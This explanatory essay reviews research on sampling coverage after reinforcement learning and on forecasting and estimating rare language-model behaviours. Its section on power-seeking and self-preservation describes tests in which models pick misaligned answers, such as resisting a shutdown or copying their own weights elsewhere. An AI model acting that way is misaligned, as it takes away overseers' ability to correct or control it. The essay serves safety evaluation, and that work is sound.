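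On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all among the 23. In a list of programming problems, the trained version solved one that the starting model had not, and failed to solve four that it had. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the starting model. Part of their evidence is that the starting model gave a high probability to solutions written by the trained one, but they checked this on only two problems.

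The sampler may have exaggerated the losses. All these tests used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Suppose a solution needs the less likely of two possible tokens at some step. If that token has a probability of 15%, the temperature reduces it to 5.3%, and top-p keeps it. If training lowers the probability to 13%, the temperature reduces it to 4.0%. The other token then exceeds 95%, so top-p removes the one the solution needs, and the model can no longer produce that solution. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

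In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) used the same sampler settings but more attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem for the smaller models. They counted the questions that each model gained and lost. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Trained model | Gained | Lost | Gained, share of questions unsolved before | Lost, share of questions solved before |
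|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 83 | 104 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes are noise, since a question with a success rate near 1 in 8,192 can appear solved in one test and unsolved in the next, even without training. Noise alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain 23 losses against 16 gains, but not 175 losses against 48 gains.

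Training looks better when gains and losses are compared as shares, because the starting models had already solved most of the questions and had few left to gain. For all but the first model, the share of unsolved questions gained was at least as high as the share of solved questions lost.

Some losses may also be harmless. For an earlier version of ProRL, 26 of the 163 lost questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If the answer is a year, a model that guesses will often get it right at least once in 2,048 attempts. If the model stops guessing, its coverage falls even though it knows as much as before. Wu and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, who count an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and the training looks better by that standard.

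The trained models' answers became less varied even when individual tokens did not. For ProRL, the average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, equivalent to a drop from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. More randomness at each step doesn't guarantee that a rare answer will appear.

### Rare solutions and new ones

In these experiments, this training mostly raised the probability of solutions that the starting model already produced occasionally. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded in 96% of single attempts and the starting model in 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Training also made some solutions too rare to find in practice. On a task of counting animals' legs, ProRL's success rate was 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the starting model's rose from 4% to 40%.

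The gains are harder to classify, because a question that the starting model failed 8,192 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.04%. No test of this kind can therefore prove that a solution is new. On three tasks, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts shown. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have made the separate steps of these tasks more reliable. A starting model that succeeds at each of ten steps 30% of the time can do every step, but it would complete the whole task only about six times in a million. If training raised the success rate to 90% per step, the model would complete the task 35% of the time.

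Training on written solutions doesn't depend on what the model samples. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problem set, once with reinforcement learning and once on written solutions. On the Minerva benchmark, the model trained with reinforcement learning gained 12 questions and lost 34, while the one trained on written solutions gained 28 and lost 18. The reinforcement learning model was still more accurate in a single attempt, at 40.8% compared with 36.0%. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than its starting model at every number of attempts.

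Sampling more answers per problem also helps reinforcement learning, though only slightly so far. A solution with a 1% chance per answer is missing from 92% of sets of eight answers and 72% of sets of 32. Yue and colleagues tried 32 answers and found slightly higher coverage, but the starting model still overtook the trained one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, usually problems ordered from easy to hard, can take a model beyond its starting abilities. This is mathematically possible. If practice on easier problems raises a solution's probability from 0.01% to 1%, its chance of appearing among eight answers rises from 0.08% to 7.7%, so training has a correct answer to reinforce more often.

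## Rare behaviour across many queries

A user who wants a rare correct solution can keep sampling until it appears. Developers have to estimate the risk of rare unwanted behaviour, such as a model resisting a shutdown, before deployment and from far fewer queries than users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts tests of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process every day. A query here is the whole text that a model receives before it answers.

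### What a clean test leaves open

By the formula for repeated draws, the highest rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence after n independent queries without a case of the behaviour is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Queries without a case | Highest plausible rate | Cases per million queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
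| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 30 |

A behaviour that occurs in one query in 10,000 will not appear in a 100-query test 99% of the time. Over 10,000 queries it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and over 100,000 queries the chance that it never occurs is about one in 22,000.

The bound holds only if the queries in use come from the same population as the test queries and the sampler has the same settings. For example, if "drive" never appeared in a test with top-p 0.95, that would be no evidence about how often plain sampling draws it.

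Sampling several outputs for the same query can tighten the bound less than sampling the same number of outputs from different queries. Suppose a test has 1,000 queries with 100 outputs each, and no output shows the behaviour. If every query carried the same risk, the 100,000 outputs would limit the rate to 0.003%. But if a few unusual queries trigger the behaviour every time, the extra outputs add no information, and up to 0.3% of queries could be of that kind. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of different queries, the number of outputs per query and the sampler settings.

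### Elicitation probability

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure the risk of each query separately. The *elicitation probability* of a query x is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour:

p(x) = P(a sampled output for x shows the behaviour)

The overall rate is the average, over all queries, of the elicitation probability p(x). A rate of one in 10,000 can mean that p(x) is 0.01% for every query, or that it is 100% for one query in 10,000 and zero for the rest. Sampling one output per query can't distinguish these cases, but repeating a query that produced the behaviour would almost always avoid it in the first case and never in the second.

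If the behaviour is one fixed output, the researchers multiply its token probabilities from a single pass, as for a memorised passage. Otherwise, they sample many outputs and count how many show the behaviour. This takes a lot of compute, and 100 outputs will usually contain no examples of it if the elicitation probability is far below 1%.

For n queries in actual use, Jones and colleagues define three measures:

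- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one case when the model gives one sampled answer to each query, 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

Suppose that 9,999 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.01% and one has a probability of 20%. The worst-query risk is 20%. The behaviour frequency is one in 10,000 at a threshold of 10%, and zero at a threshold of 50%. The aggregate risk is 71%, and blocking the worst query would only reduce it to 63%.

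### Extending a straight line

The three measures depend heavily on the most dangerous queries, which a small test probably doesn't contain. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. With 1,000 test queries, one can read off Q(100) and roughly Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) has to come from a forecast. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m test queries.
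2. Convert each into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of test queries with a score at least that high.
4. Set S to 1/n, solve for the score, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Solving for the score gives −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the paper's previous line.) The slope a is negative, so the score rises with n. Any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

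In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. A line through just these two points gives the following forecast:

| Queries, n | Score | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | one in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | one in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.22% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

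Each tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to the score and so multiplies −ln Q by the same factor, here two thirds. This means −ln Q follows a power law in n, though the power law in repeated problem solving is for a different quantity. The forecast is sensitive to the highest elicitation probability in the test. If that probability had been one in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.03%, about 50 times lower. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

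The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types. For one of these, the Gumbel, the share of values above ψ falls exponentially as ψ rises, so the logarithm of that share plotted against ψ is a straight line.

It is less clear why the scores should follow the Gumbel type rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with language model training, where the log of the loss falls steadily as the log of compute rises. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so they expected a similar pattern. The line implies that, with enough queries, some query will produce the behaviour almost every time. If something in the model kept every query's probability of producing the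 behaviour below 5%, the forecast would eventually be too high.

### Accuracy of the forecasts

The larger set of tests concerned requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 topics, a Claude model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers split these into test sets, most with between 100 and 1,000 queries, and sets of at least 10,000 that stood in for actual use. They then compared the forecasts from the test sets with the values measured in the larger sets. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

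For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores and extrapolated from it. They call this the log-normal method because it treats −ln p as log-normally distributed. It relies on typical queries, whereas the Gumbel method uses only the ten worst.

The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from the multiple-choice tests described below.

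| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, which is large for a safety estimate, although the probabilities were tiny and the absolute errors were below 0.02. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the Gumbel forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

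Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries reduced the Gumbel method's error in worst-query risk by 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal method. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets halved the Gumbel method's remaining error in behaviour frequency, so that error was partly random variation between test sets. Averaging barely helped the log-normal method, which was off by a factor of thousands in the same direction nearly every time. This is probably because the tail of a normal distribution falls off faster than the exponential tail of the Gumbel distribution, so a normal curve that fits typical queries well can make the worst ones seem nearly impossible.

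Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel method's forecast of worst-query risk was too low in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method's in 72%. Jones and colleagues expect an unbiased method to be too low in 50% of cases. But Q(n) is the value that one query in n reaches, so the chance that at least one of n queries reaches it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63%. Even a perfect forecast of Q(n) would be too low that often, so the Gumbel forecasts ran higher than the comparison with 50% suggests.

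These results come from computed probabilities of fixed outputs, or of single words within them. A real answer can convey the same information in many ways, so the researchers ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku with sampled answers, using 10,000 queries and 100 answers per query, or 500 where cases were very rare. The forecast's average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the test would stay the highest. When the true maximum exceeded 50% but no test query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. An answer counted if it contained a certain word, which is only a rough sign that it was correct, and the check covered at most 10,000 deployment queries.

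### Power-seeking and self-preservation

The second set of tests dealt with the model's own choices. Developers usually adapt a model to a product with a *system prompt*, instructions placed before the user's message. Any of these prompts might happen to make the model behave badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales, medicine and education, and in 15 tones.

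Each prompt came before a question with two possible answers. There were 41 questions about gaining power, 33 about self-preservation and 33 about self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights or other important information elsewhere. One question was whether the model would resist or accept a temporary shutdown for an update. The elicitation probability was the probability of the misaligned answer, computed from the model's output.

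The errors in worst-query risk look very small in the table, partly because many probabilities were already high in the test and could not rise much further. In tests where no prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than the other one, the average absolute error was 14 percentage points for the Gumbel method and 18 for the log-normal method. The two methods did about equally well on scores averaged over ten questions. The Gumbel method's advantage was again clearest in behaviour frequency, which here means the share of system prompts that made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

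Answers to some of the questions are weak evidence of misalignment. In one, a government agency offers a model the choice between analysing data for existing policies and creating new ones, and creating new policies counts as seeking power. A model might choose that because it sounds more interesting. This makes a forecast rate harder to interpret as a rate of misalignment, though it doesn't affect the forecast's accuracy. Jones and colleagues also warn that a model's choice between two given options may differ from what it does in open-ended use.

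The larger limitation is that the experiments differ from real use. Claude models wrote all the queries, and the test queries came from the same source as those that stood in for real use. Users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and some deliberately look for weaknesses. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, because checking a longer forecast would take millions to billions of queries. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, and the straight lines they found give some support, but no one has checked it there.

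### Rare inputs under greedy decoding

When there are two possible answers, greedy decoding picks the misaligned one whenever its probability exceeds 50%. Suppose that probability is 1% for 9,990 system prompts and 60% for ten others. Plain sampling, with one answer per prompt, produces about 106 misaligned answers. Greedy decoding produces ten, all from the 60% prompts, which now lead to the misaligned answer every time.

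Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but not the variation among queries. Given only "She took the dog for a", it always writes "walk". But if that phrase follows a statement that the nearest vet is forty miles away, "drive" may be the most probable token. If one in a million preceding texts has this effect, greedy decoding writes "drive" in one case in a million.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate such rates. They used three small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs were random strings of tokens, each token drawn independently of the others. One of the eight kinds of input consisted of English words in random order, another of fragments of Python code. The quantity to estimate was

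P(t) = P(token t has the highest logit after a random input).

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran every model on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs of each kind. They then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method a budget of about 65,536 runs. With that budget, a token with a probability of one in ten million has less than a 1% chance of appearing even once. Plain counting would give zero for nearly all such tokens, and a zero could mean one in 10¹⁰ or one in 10²⁰.

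### Searching for the inputs

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, one that contains more inputs likely to produce the target token, and then corrects for the change. If D(x) is the original probability of input x and G(x) is its probability under the new distribution, then

P(t) = average over inputs x from G of [D(x)/G(x) if x produces t, otherwise 0].

Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million, and the new distribution makes every input that produces it 10,000 times as likely. The token now appears in 1% of runs, or about 655 of 65,536. Each appearance is weighted by 1/10,000, so the estimate is still one in a million.

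Wu and Hilton constructed the new distribution in two ways. The simpler method treats each input position separately. It estimates how much each possible token there would raise the target's logit, and gives more probability to tokens with higher estimates. The other method takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs where the target's logit is high. It can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination, which may be why it did better on the largest model.

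Importance sampling is, in principle, correct on average over many runs. But when inputs that produce the target are hard to find, most runs find none and return zero, and only rare runs with very large values bring the average up to the correct value. A single estimate is therefore usually too low.

### Recombining activations

The other approach doesn't need an input that produces the target. It uses the model's hidden state, here a list of 512 numbers. Wu and Hilton recorded the hidden states for 65,536 random inputs and transformed them so that the numbers were uncorrelated. They then split each hidden state into its component in the direction that matters most for the target token and the remainder.

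Combining each of the 65,536 first parts with each of the 65,536 second parts gives about 4.3 billion artificial hidden states. The estimate is the share of these states in which the target has the highest logit. Sorting the first parts lets the program compute this share without checking every pair.

Recombination is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Suppose the target needs a large value in both parts, and each part is large in one input in 1,000. Recombination then estimates a probability of one in a million. The true probability is zero if the two are never large together in real inputs, and one in 1,000 if they always are, so the estimate can be too high or far too low. With many more runs than the budget allowed, recombination stopped improving while still less accurate than importance sampling, so the false assumption of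 independence limited it more than the number of samples did.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by

r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. The table shows the average loss, where lower is better. "Constant" is the loss from using the best single estimate for every token, which is about as well as plain counting could do.

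| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombination | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that use the hidden state, because in some cases no search could succeed. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular hash would be practically impossible, but the probability of that hash would be easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

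### Splitting a rare event into common ones

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare event through a series of less demanding ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied it to hidden states in the same three models. Their score for a hidden state is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target wins when the score rises above zero. The program works as follows:

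1. Start with 2,000 hidden states from random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that 40% of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each one around at random for 900 steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level until the level reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round. If 40% survive each round, about 23 rounds give an estimate of one in a billion, even though no single round depends on an event rarer than 40%.

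The random moves in step 4 require a description of which hidden states are likely. Parulekar and Liu fitted a simple distribution, in which the transformed numbers are independent of one another and extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. The method therefore estimates the target's probability under this fitted distribution, not the real one. They compared versions of the method using 12 target tokens on strings of hexadecimal characters, the hardest kind of input. When they used a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with one for their usual version.

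### Which way the estimates err

Parulekar and Liu object to the adjustment that Wu and Hilton made before scoring, because it requires the true probabilities of similar tokens, and in practice nobody would have these. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. If q is the true probability, it is

q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to the estimate.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and α sets the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates. With α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of 2.96. With α = 2, the formula is the one Wu and Hilton used, which gives a larger loss for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor.

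| Model and α | Importance sampling, separate positions | Importance sampling, random walk | Recombination | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer, α = 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers, α = 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers, α = 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

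Importance sampling, the best approach in 2024, is now the worst. Its estimates of zero now count in full, whereas the earlier adjustment replaced them with a reasonable small number. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the recombination code, which improved its results. However, the penalty for a zero depends partly on the choice of ε, and a larger value would reduce it. At α = 1.5 and their value of ε, the penalty is about 3,400 for a token with a probability of one in 100,000 and about 30 for a token with a probability of one in a billion.

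Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting is less biased, but its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are far too low. Repeating splitting for the same token gives nearly the same answer, so the errors depend on the token and averaging several runs doesn't reduce them. The better method therefore depends on the consequences of a mistake. Someone screening for a catastrophic failure may prefer recombination because overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, while someone who has to investigate every alarm may prefer splitting. Splitting is also slower, taking 408 seconds per token on the two-layer model compared with 1.3 seconds for recombination.

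The true values are uncertain at the lowest probabilities. A token at one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives its measured probability a standard error of 48%. At one in 100 million, the standard error is 15%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat recombination at every model size with α = 1.5. Selecting tokens by measured probability also likely let in some that were rarer than one in a billion but had appeared unusually often by chance. An accurate estimate for such a token would look too low.

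It is unclear how these results carry over to larger models. The networks had at most four layers, the inputs were random strings, and each event was a single token, which a developer could block. A hidden state produced by recombination or splitting may not correspond to any possible text, whereas importance sampling yields an actual input that triggers the behaviour, which the developer can examine and use in further training.

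Some work from 2026 studies complete answers. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues that estimates the elicitation probability of a single fixed query. It alters the model's activations to make unwanted answers more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the answers to match the original model. This needs far fewer samples than plain counting. Forecasts for a larger number of queries depend on small elicitation probabilities that 100 sampled answers per query can't measure, and this method could estimate them.
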